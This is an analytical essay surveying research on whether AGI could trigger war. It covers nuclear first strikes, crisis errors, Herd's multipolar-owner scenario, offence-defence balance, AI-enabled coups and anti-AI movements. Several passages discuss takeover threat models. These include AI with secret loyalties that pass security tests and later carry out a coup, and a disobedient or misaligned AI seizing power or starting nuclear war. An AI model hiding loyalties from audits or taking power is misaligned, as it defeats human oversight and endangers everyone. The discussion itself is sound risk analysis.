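Nuclear weapons discourage an attack only if the victim can still use them afterwards. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. A government that expected to lose its deterrent this way might be tempted to act before that happened.

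Fearon, whose essay is in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks these fears are exaggerated. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first, so a weak state can deter a much stronger one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet it is quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that deterrence would still work if AGI gave a rival a much bigger economy or better drones. To overcome it, the rival would need a first strike that destroyed practically every weapon or a defence that stopped practically every bomb.

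A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If the victim has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, the chance of sinking all 12 is only about 54 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is about a one in nine chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The chances may not be independent, since a new kind of sensor might reveal every submarine at once. That would improve the attacker's odds, but an unexpected fault in the sensor could then leave the whole fleet intact.

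The victim can also make its weapons harder to find. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that an endangered state can keep adding decoys until no computer could find the real weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) likewise recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where hostile navies could not follow them. A cyberattack might cut the links between a government and its missiles, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. States can also disconnect their nuclear command systems from other networks more thoroughly than they do now.

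Missile defence faces a similar problem. Fearon notes that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and that an attacker can surround real warheads with cheap decoys. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that arrived another way. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and Fearon asks why they could not do the same with small nuclear devices. Unmanned submarines could also carry such devices into ports.

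This reply is strong against claims about expert-level AGI, because much of it rests on obstacles that thousands of extra experts would not remove: machinery, geography and the impossibility of a rehearsal. It is weaker against superintelligence. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, though he thinks sensible discussion of policy becomes impossible once anyone is free to credit AI with any power at all. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

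Another difficulty is that decoys and new submarines take years to build. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that the arms race to make those forces safe again would bring its own dangers. He still guesses that a planned attack is unlikely, since few leaders would risk their cities on something they could not test. He thinks it more likely that two governments in an intense crisis would each fear that the other was about to strike.

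If Fearon is right, the drop from 0.5 to 0.05 in the worked example is far too steep for a nuclear state. Suppose B's deterrent survives and its bargaining power falls only to 0.4. Even if B is certain that A will get AGI, peace is then worth 4.6 to B, so B gains from war only if its losses from fighting are less than 0.4.

His argument leaves more room for wars over territory that neither side regards as vital. He thinks that AI which picked out targets faster could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour defenders on balance, because attacking troops have to cross open ground. When nuclear powers fight over something that matters to both, he thinks the contest resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so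 a conventional war could turn nuclear.

### Mistakes in a crisis

A state starts a pre-emptive war when it expects an enemy to strike at any moment, and a preventive war when the danger is more distant. In his 1995 article, Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Yet neither can trust the other to keep a truce and not shoot him in the back.

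In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time. Attacking is then worth $45 to each side, and only splits that give both at least that much will hold, so the range of safe deals shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. If the attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $60 to each side, and no split of $100 can give both sides that much. AI that found submarines or disabled command networks might increase the temptation to attack first in this way, even if it could not guarantee victory.

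Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often caused a war by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about this advantage, yet they had stayed at peace while holding the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage worsens other causes of war by leaving the two sides fewer deals that both would accept and keep.

Rendall and colleagues worry that AI would leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. A race would speed up the automation of warfare, and governments might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but Rendall and colleagues are not convinced that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They note that the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as the "dead hand", and that a weaker state that was falling behind might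 see automation as a way to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. That might deter an enemy, but it would also leave people less opportunity to notice a false alarm.

They give several reasons why AI could make bad decisions in such a position. It might miss things that people understand intuitively, repeat biases in its training data, or be deceived by an enemy. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI that assumed its opponent was rational might have made errors in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. People could also trust the AI too much or act hastily on a flood of AI-generated information. A government might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its weapons.

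The same paper acknowledges that AI could lead to more rational decisions, and that AGI might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception. Fearon adds that commanders are less confident that a complicated attack will work when any system might contain a hidden enemy program. If both sides had this worry, they could be slightly less willing to start a war. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not begin by accident. A faulty warning may frighten a government, but somebody still has to decide to fight. If states handed that decision to machines, the historical record would be a much weaker guide to the future.

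### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the collection she produced with colleagues that reaching AGI sooner could make the world more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before it arrives, when nobody knows how far rivals have got or what they intend. She points to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

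In her view, AGI could reduce this uncertainty by helping leaders predict how others will react. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use AGI to estimate the economic damage, the political reaction in the target country and the chance that the target's allies would join in. Rival governments could run separate systems but agree on some assumptions and ways of presenting the results. Even partial agreement about a move's likely effects might keep a crisis under control.

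Kreps does not recommend speed alone. She assumes that governments and companies can follow one another's progress through test results, computing power in use and other visible signs. She acknowledges that a country that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also accepts that AI can make errors, and that leaders who trust it too much could start a war because of them.

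Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who writes in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous. Companies that used to hold a new model back for months now often report only days or weeks of external testing. He expects governments to face similar pressure as they adopt AI for national security. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so they may mean quite different things by "fast" progress.

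Kreps's argument works much better for private information than for commitment problems. Better forecasts could stop two states from both expecting to win. But if B learned from the forecasts that its rival really was about to become dominant, B would be more willing to fight. In the worked example, B would accept losses from war of up to 0.31 if it thought the shift was 20 per cent likely, and up to 3.55 if it was certain. The LessWrong essay, which favours openness on balance, also warns that learning more about a rival's AI could make a country more afraid of it.

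A faster shift in power makes the commitment problem worse. Suppose B's chance of winning a war falls by 0.05 each period, from 0.5 in the first to 0.05 in the tenth, instead of falling all at once. A can keep the peace by giving B 0.95 in the first period, 0.85 in the second, and so on down to 0.05 in the tenth. These shares add up to 5, which is what war is worth to B before subtracting the damage from fighting. At every later stage, the shares still to come equal what B could expect to win by fighting then, so neither side ever gains by starting a war. If the whole decline comes right after the first period, A would have to give B 4.55 in that period to match this offer, but it has only 1 to give.

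A slow change in power leaves room for a deal that a sudden one would rule out. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, and criticises the idea of a sprint to a single finish line. If most of AGI's power comes from this kind of adoption, the two governments should have years to adjust their bargain. They would have much less time if AI suddenly let one of them break into the other's military networks, because the threatened government would have little to gain by waiting.

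## What happens if many people each control an AGI?

Two competing governments each have only one rival to watch, but AGI might spread as other software does, until hundreds of companies, groups and individuals each had their own. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that this could end in disaster even if every AGI did exactly what its owner wanted. He posted the essay on LessWrong, where he asked readers to prove him wrong and debated them at length in the comments.

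### Herd's argument

Herd expects the people who run AGI projects to build AGI that obeys them, because they tend to like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. He also thinks this kind is easier to build than AGI that acts for the good of all humanity, partly because an owner who notices that an obedient AGI is going wrong can tell it to stop.

The first owner could then use AGI for a pivotal act, which would stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. Herd originally thought this would probably not happen. If AI improves gradually, the first AGI will have no miraculous weapon, so its owner would have to hack into rival projects, sabotage them, and then watch for new ones worldwide. The attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. A company's head might not dare to try it. A government probably would, but its attack would be more likely to escalate.

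If nobody acts, AGI spreads and improves until many people own AGIs that can improve themselves without human help. Eventually one owner tells an AGI to hide, build automated factories somewhere remote, and use them to gain intelligence and weapons until it can defeat everyone else. Such growth is exponential, so a small head start can become a huge lead. A project that doubled in size every month would be about 4,000 times as big after a year. Herd concludes that the first owner to attack would probably win.

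He compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once, because an owner who has lost everything in a surprise attack can't punish the attacker. Two petrol stations, by contrast, can learn to keep their prices up because either can punish the other's price cut the next day.

The most ruthless owner also has the least reason to delay an attack. Decent owners would hesitate to order one that might kill millions of people and would hope the others felt the same, but someone who didn't mind the deaths would go ahead. Herd fears that the worst person with an AGI would therefore decide everyone's future, possibly causing extinction or permanent tyranny.

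An AGI that could do all this would be far more capable than a human expert. One reader pointed out that an early AGI might help with AI research but still need a huge cluster of chips, which is hard to hide, or extremely precise factories, which are hard to build. Herd replied that he meant AGI that needed no people. The danger would then begin only once robots about as capable as humans were on sale, which he expected within ten years. He worried that people would grow complacent in the meantime and let AGI spread while it still seemed fairly safe. In Herd's scenario, expert-level AGI would therefore arrive before any war.

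### Would the first owners stop everyone else?

Herd soon changed his mind about the pivotal act. In later edits he wrote that the danger of letting AGI spread seemed so obvious that the first owners would probably try to stop the spread, even at great risk. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, promise to share the benefits of their own AGI, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. But his sketch of how a government might do this includes sabotaging foreign projects and, if that failed, perhaps assassinating the people who ran them.

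A reader found a contradiction in the original argument. If the first attack wins, it is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If they are too difficult, even a victorious attacker can't stop somebody else from building another AGI and taking over. Herd answered that an attack can succeed and still kill many people. A decent AGI owner might therefore delay until an attack would kill even more, and by then a worse person might have attacked first.

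This reply saves the argument by making it depend on the owners' character. The first owners could act, but those with scruples don't. Timing could also explain the difference, since someone who attacks five years later has a much better AGI than the first owner had. But by then the victims have better AGI too, so the attacker needs an advantage over them that the first owner lacked.

Readers gave other reasons to doubt that anyone would attempt a pivotal act. It would be illegal, and AI companies have shown no sign of planning one. A government might be more willing, but the United States let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb when an early attack could arguably have preserved the American monopoly. Andrew Critch argues in *Pivotal act intentions* that the usual case for such an act is flawed and that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. One possible harm is that if a company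 said it meant to shut down all its competitors by force, they would have a strong reason to hurry, hide their work or strike first.

### When does the attacker have the advantage?

Herd's conclusion depends on offence dominance. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the idea comes from international relations and military strategy, where scholars use it to assess how likely conflict is. Eli Tyre, in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, breaks it down to find out when the world would need a pivotal act. In Tyre's analysis, two things must be true of at least one way of fighting:

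- it favours the attacker, or it favours the more intelligent side so strongly that extra resources can't make up the difference;
- someone can develop and use it cheaply or secretly.

To explain the role of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other 150, that each command a fleet of drones. If the less intelligent AI can win with a few more drones, material resources decide the war, and humanity starts with nearly all of them. If the less intelligent AI would need a thousand times as many drones, even a slightly more intelligent enemy is extremely dangerous.

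Nuclear weapons meet the first condition but not the second. A country can do little to prevent a missile attack except threaten to retaliate. But building the weapons takes scarce uranium and a complicated industrial process, so governments have been able to limit them to about nine states. A weapon that anyone could make with ordinary materials would be much harder to control.

Tyre expects both conditions to hold, because the attacker can choose how to attack, while the defender has to be ready for every method. If there are ten possible methods, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all ten do is 35 per cent. New technology then brings new methods. If it adds ten more with the same odds, the chance that all twenty favour the defender falls to 12 per cent.

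History doesn't fit this reasoning very well. A reader told Tyre that it seems to imply Russia should have defeated Ukraine easily, since Russia could choose among many methods of attack. The reader also noted that German submarines once had a stranglehold on Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but winning there would not have won the First World War. Tyre was unsure how to answer, and suggested that aggressors usually want to take something from their victims, not annihilate them. Russia has nuclear weapons that could destroy Ukraine, but it has not used them. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from wars of conquest about an attacker who is content to destroy, though they are a better guide to how an AGI owner might act if they want a populated world to rule.

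Steve Byrnes reached a conclusion similar to Tyre's in a 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Herd says Byrnes focuses on misaligned AGI that attacks early, before people have had time to secure their networks and institutions, and especially on the possibility that it starts a full nuclear war. Such an AGI would not need a secret industrial base, because the weapons already exist. Herd considers this scenario less likely than his own because he expects AGI to mostly follow instructions and the first people who control it to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

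### How much does the number of owners matter?

Suppose each owner of an AGI has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching an all-out attack in any given year. With nine owners, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or 8.6 per cent. With a thousand owners, an attack in the same period is almost certain.

| Owners | Chance of at least one attack in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
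| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

The 0.1 per cent is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that each owner decides independently. But a single crisis could alarm many owners at once, and those using copies of the same AI might all get the same advice. In the extreme case, where either everyone attacks or nobody does, the chance of an attack over ten years is only about 1 per cent, however many owners there are. The owners' influence on one another could also raise the risk, because someone with 999 potential enemies has more reason to fear a surprise attack than someone with eight, and may be quicker to attack first.

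The yearly chance might also fall as owners built safeguards and got used to one another. If it halved every year, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be 1.8 per cent with nine owners. With a thousand owners it would still be 86 per cent, because half of the danger comes in the first year. But the yearly chance could just as well rise if improvements in AGI made victory look more certain.

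Some owners would be much more dangerous than others. Suppose that ten of the thousand each have a 10 per cent chance of attacking every year, and the other 990 would never attack. The average yearly chance is still 0.1 per cent, and an attack within ten years is still almost certain, but keeping AGI from those ten people would remove the danger. The first nine owners would probably be governments and large companies with a great deal to lose, but a thousand owners could easily include the teenagers and "malcontents" whom Herd worries about.

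Finally, most attacks might fail. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years would be about 10 per cent with a thousand owners and less than 0.1 per cent with nine. Even a successful attack might leave most people alive, since an attacker can win by disarming the other owners.

### Nine nuclear states without a nuclear war

The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest we have to a test of these numbers. Nine states have them, and no two have fought a nuclear war. Herd makes this comparison himself but finds it only partly reassuring, because nine is so few.

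States have had nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting each state's years separately. If each state had a 1 per cent chance every year of starting an all-out nuclear war, the chance of getting this far without one would be less than 1 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 60 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 1 per cent but hardly any evidence against 0.1 per cent, which is enough to make an attack almost certain with a thousand AGI owners.

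A reader suggested that having more AGI owners might make the world safer, because anyone who attacked would face a natural coalition of all the owners who wanted to survive, and each new owner would make it bigger. Herd conceded that nuclear deterrence might grow stronger with more nuclear states, because an attacker would be more certain of retaliation. But he thinks AGI could let an attacker win without retaliation. It could also make allies and trade unnecessary by inventing and building whatever its owner needs.

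The first of these claims conflicts with Fearon's view that nuclear forces would be very hard to disarm. If Fearon is right about expert-level AGI, a private owner who attacked a nuclear state would still face a devastating response, as long as the state knew whom to blame. Identifying the attacker would be harder with a thousand suspects than with nine.

### Would defenders with AGI be safe?

Most people with an AGI would presumably want the world to survive. Readers told Herd that these defenders would start with far more resources than any attacker, and that their resources could also grow exponentially. If both sides doubled their resources every month, defenders who began with ten times as much would still have ten times as much a year later.

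Herd replied that the two sides would not start at the same time. The worst owner, he said, would be the first to turn everything over to military production, while better people would be reluctant to upend the world to do the same. If the attacker's strength doubled every month and the defenders' did not grow, the attacker would overcome a tenfold disadvantage in less than three and a half months. Herd also thinks that physics favours attack, since it is easy to release a lot of energy and hard to build anything that can withstand it. But he accepted that the real balance between attack and defence is unknown.

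Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that the owners of defensive AI have to obey the law, while an attacker can ignore it. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has little right to touch anyone else's. The police can act only after someone has broken the law, and only in their own country. An army can act abroad, but the other country may treat this as an act of war. Meanwhile, the attacker can rob banks and break into data centres. But defenders also have advantages, such as money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

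Obedient AGI makes this legal problem worse. A company whose AI malfunctions will usually let others help stop it, but an owner who ordered the attack or thinks the AI is harmless will not. Barten and Martin note that defenders might then have to wait until the AI does something illegal, by which time it could be too late. A government could pass emergency laws to avoid the wait, but only if it recognised the danger in time.

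Barten and Martin recommend several layers of defence, so that each covers the gaps in the others. They admit that this fails if an attacker can take over by winning in a single field. They estimate that attackers have a strong advantage in biology today and a moderate one in computer networks, but they call these estimates speculative and are less certain about persuasion and physical defence. They conclude that the overall balance between attack and defence is uncertain. In a comment on the post, Herd wrote that such defences might work against AGI for months or years but would not hold against superintelligence. Barten replied that experts have reached no consensus and that people should prepare for both possibilities.

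Even in computer security, people disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* calls the idea of a single balance a misconception.

One reason is that the balance between attack and defense can change with how much effort both sides make. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The polarity problem* draws on earlier research showing that attackers may do better when both sides invest a little, and defenders when both invest a lot. Suppose a network has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw the defender has missed.

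| Each side's chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

AGI that made both sides better at finding flaws could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. A defender with excellent AGI might be quite safe, but the world would first have to get through the years when AI could find many flaws but not nearly all of them. The table also assumes that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, but real organisations can take months.

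Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also explain when a first strike would work. They discuss AGIs that act on their own, but the timing is the same for AGIs with owners. The leader's attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the follower's lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes three. A follower 15 days behind is ready on day 18, so the attack fails, but one 60 days behind is not ready until day 63, more than a month after the attack.

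As more groups build AGI, more people could attack, but each tends to have less of a head start. Herd's argument holds only if the first effect outweighs the second. That could happen if attackers were able to hide, since followers may not hurry to prepare a defence when they don't know that anyone is preparing an attack.

### Spread or concentration

Anyone convinced by Herd's argument will want to keep the number of AGI owners small. *Would concentration of power be bad* gives a reason to start early. As AI methods improve, training a dangerous system gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. A government can watch a few giant data centres fairly easily, but if ordinary computers were enough to train one, it would have to watch almost everyone and would still miss some people.

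The opposing fear is that whoever carries out surveillance would be dangerous. Herd considers universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGI owners, possibly with encryption that protects people's privacy, though he doesn't know whether this is feasible. A reader replied that nobody knows exactly which activities such a system would have to detect, that criminal groups and failed states would be hard to cover, and that the policy would be among the least popular possible. This reader thought it unreasonable to be more than 70 per cent confident that the system would work even technically. Another reader observed that people without power have rarely done well under a single ruler who had no rivals to fear. Herd agreed that this was a valid concern.

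Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AGIs. If each AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, people who rely on a single AGI have a 10 per cent chance of a good future. Among a hundred AGIs, about ten would share those values, and they could bargain and form alliances on humanity's behalf. The same reasoning applies to the AGIs' owners if only one in ten is decent.

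But if nine in ten owners are decent, a single owner will probably be decent, while a group of a hundred will almost certainly include several who are not. Whether those few could destroy everyone else depends again on the balance between attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AGIs, and their preference for many AGIs depends on such wars being rare.

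The choice also depends on which disaster someone most wants to avoid. Someone who cares only about extinction should accept more concentration of power than someone who thinks endless tyranny would be just as bad.

Herd sees some hope in a compromise where a few owners with similar values act together to stop AGI from spreading further. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of. The worked example gives a similar result. With nine owners, the chance of at least one attack is 8.6 per cent over ten years and 59 per cent over a century.

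## Could the struggle begin inside a country or among weaker powers?

If only a few people controlled AGI, fewer could launch an attack, but those few would gain great power over everyone else in their countries. One of them might use AGI to seize the state, or the public might turn against the people building it. A war between weaker countries might also draw in the governments that own AGI. Any of these could start a struggle without a great power trying to stop a rival's AGI programme.

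### Coups that need fewer people

Overthrowing a government normally requires soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that if AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group or even one person could seize power without winning anyone over, even in an established democracy. They describe three main risk factors. A president or general could replace people with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could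 have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and could use it to gather power until nobody could stop them.

A smaller plot is also easier to hide. If each accomplice independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 500 accomplices has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, while one with ten has about a 90 per cent chance.

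Expert-level AGI would remove only part of the obstacle. It could plan the coup, run ministries and search millions of private messages for signs of resistance, but the plotters of 1991 failed because they lacked men willing to attack a building. Until someone builds large numbers of capable robots, a usurper will still need armed people, who can refuse. To keep other obstacles in place too, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several institutions, so that no small group has sole use of it.

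Governments and companies already disagree about who should set the limits on military AI. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which would have forced Amazon, Google and others to cut ties with it, and Anthropic sued. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained about depending on one provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

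Both sides had legitimate fears. Limits on surveillance would make it harder for a president to crush opponents, but a company that could restrict an army's AI during a war would have power that nobody elected it to hold. Reason, a libertarian magazine, would rather train AI itself to respect civil liberties, but that would help only if a ruler could not retrain it. In May 2026 the two sides were still fighting in court and negotiating in private, and the dispute was far from a coup.

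It is also unclear why a coup would kill everyone. A person who seizes power wants to live to use it and probably wants subjects, so a successful coup would probably end in tyranny. A half-successful coup could be deadlier, because the armed forces of a nuclear state might split, with each side holding some of its weapons, and a foreign government that feared the new ruler might start a preventive war. But during the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev off from the equipment he needed to authorise a nuclear launch, and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

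AI could also remove one reason rulers have for keeping their subjects alive. A dictator who relies on human workers and soldiers has to feed them, but one with enough AI and robots could let his subjects starve. Even so, he would gain little by killing them all, and he would presumably keep himself, his family and his friends alive.

Extinction is easier to explain if the AI disobeys. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a usurper has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own aims would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that alignment was working. A coup with obedient AI could well be an existential catastrophe if the tyranny never ended, but it probably wouldn't cause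 extinction.

### A revolt against the builders

The public might fight back while rulers and companies still needed its cooperation. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, raises the possibility of a war over superintelligence itself. Torres is responding to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy superintelligent AI. Torres objects that the people who want this have not thought hard about how the change from human rule to AI rule would happen, and claims that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want AI to take over. Torres presents war as a hypothesis about what might happen and advocates only debate and persuasion.

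The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted such a war much earlier. He had written a book-length version of his argument by 2001 and summarised it in *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008. His "artilects", or artificial intellects, would have trillions of trillions of times a person's mental capacity. "Cosmists" want to build them, partly out of something like religious awe. "Terrans" want to prevent this because artilects might come to see people as pests and exterminate them. "Cyborgs" hope to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains, and the Terrans treat them as enemies too.

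In de Garis's account, the conflict builds up over decades. Household robots get cleverer every year, people become alarmed, and political parties form over whether to keep making machines smarter. Then opponents assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans know they would lose a war against artilects, so they have to strike before anyone completes one. They accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. They seize the world government that de Garis expects by the middle of the century and begin a purge, but the Cosmists expected this and have armed themselves. The Terrans reason like a state that starts a preventive war, except that their enemy is a political faction.

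De Garis expects billions of deaths because he extends a graph of deaths in major wars, from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three points are a very weak basis for a forecast. Extending the growth between 1815 and 1945 to 2090 at a constant percentage rate gives about 4 billion deaths if the Second World War killed 50 million people, but 17 billion, about twice the number of people now alive, if it killed 100 million. De Garis's war could also leave billions of survivors, and the Terrans, who would be fighting to save the species, would have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might destroy it.

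### How many people want superintelligence?

De Garis used to ask his lecture audiences whether to build artilects despite the risk of their wiping out humanity. The audiences usually split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other, which seems to conflict with Torres's claim that almost everyone is on one side. But people who go to talks about artificial brains aren't typical, and the two questions differ, since someone might want superintelligence to cure diseases without wanting it to rule.

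Polling in the United States gives Torres partial support. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until its makers could show that it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. Most respondents therefore opposed building superintelligence now, but some of them would accept a safe version, and Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Torres may still be right that very few people want AI to rule them.

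If Torres is right, however, a long war seems less likely. A few thousand builders with no public support could not raise an army, and a government could use ordinary police to close their laboratories. An even split, like the one in de Garis's audiences, would give both sides voters, money and soldiers. A tiny minority could fight everyone else only if it had AI and robots to fight for it, as in the coup scenario.

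The two camps may also be less distinct than Torres and de Garis suggest. Torres calls the enthusiasts "TESCREALists", after an acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Not everyone who builds AI wants it in charge. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that superintelligence was arriving and wrote in the same post that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", which makes him hard to classify as either a Cosmist or a Terran, in de Garis's terms.

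### Protest, law and sabotage

Opposition to AI may remain political. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, quoted in Common Dreams, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until the country has strong safeguards. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a movement in Virginia that brought together nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists and fights data centres with protests and legal action.

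These methods sometimes work. Local opposition has already led developers to cancel data-centre projects. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump was embracing some regulation by March 2026 because public discontent threatened him before the midterm elections. In the same plan, he encouraged companies to build data centres quickly and sought to override state AI laws, so opponents got only a little of what they wanted. Still, people who can win something by voting and suing have less reason to attack factories.

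States have also survived violent opposition to new technology. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, wrecked machinery in many mills until the government sent in troops and hanged some of the Luddites. Reason magazine describes an 1889 cartoon that condemned electricity as an "unrestrained demon" after a lineman died in a tangle of wires, but electricity spread anyway. Arson or assassination aimed at AI companies would be a matter for the police and would not come close to threatening humanity. Opponents of AI would be far more dangerous if they won control of a nuclear state and threatened AI projects abroad, but that would again be a contest between great powers.

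Societies may still find AI harder to absorb than looms or electric wires. People who lose an election can usually try again at the next one, but those who believe that superintelligence will permanently end human rule expect no second chance and may think violence is justified while there is still time. Workers have also won many concessions from employers and governments that needed their labour, and strikes would lose most of their force if AI could do the work. Opponents therefore have a reason to act early, though this gives them no better means of winning.

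### Wars among weaker powers

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers civil wars, proxy wars, conflicts with armed groups, and wars in which at least one side is a weaker state. The paper starts from the default assumption that, once AI is advanced, these smaller conflicts are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power war. It tests this against the alternative that they matter at least a tenth as much. Its three sub-hypotheses are that smaller conflicts make great-power war more likely, increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and increase the expected harm from losing control of AI.

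To model how a small war could become a great-power war, the authors multiply four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody calms the crisis. They assign no numbers to these quantities, but invented ones can illustrate how the formula works.

| | Before advanced AI | With advanced AI |
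|---|---|---|
| New smaller wars a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that great powers join on opposite sides | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that this creates pressure to escalate | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that nobody calms the crisis | 10% | 20% |
| Great-power wars a year | 0.004 | 0.018 |

Great-power war becomes 4.5 times as frequent, rising from about once in 250 years to about once in 56 years, even though no figure in the first four rows more than doubles.

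Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make this more likely by giving leaders less time to decide, filling the news with convincing fakes and making it harder for a great power to restrain the side it supports. They are particularly worried about India and Pakistan, which for the first time have opposing great powers as patrons. In Sudan, where six outside states are involved, Russian and American naval forces operate near each other. Smaller wars also let armies try out AI weapons, which could speed up an arms race. In 2024 the world had 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. But AI might also help leaders manage a crisis or expose a fake. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they judged only the direction of each change, not its size, so the effects could be much smaller than in the table.

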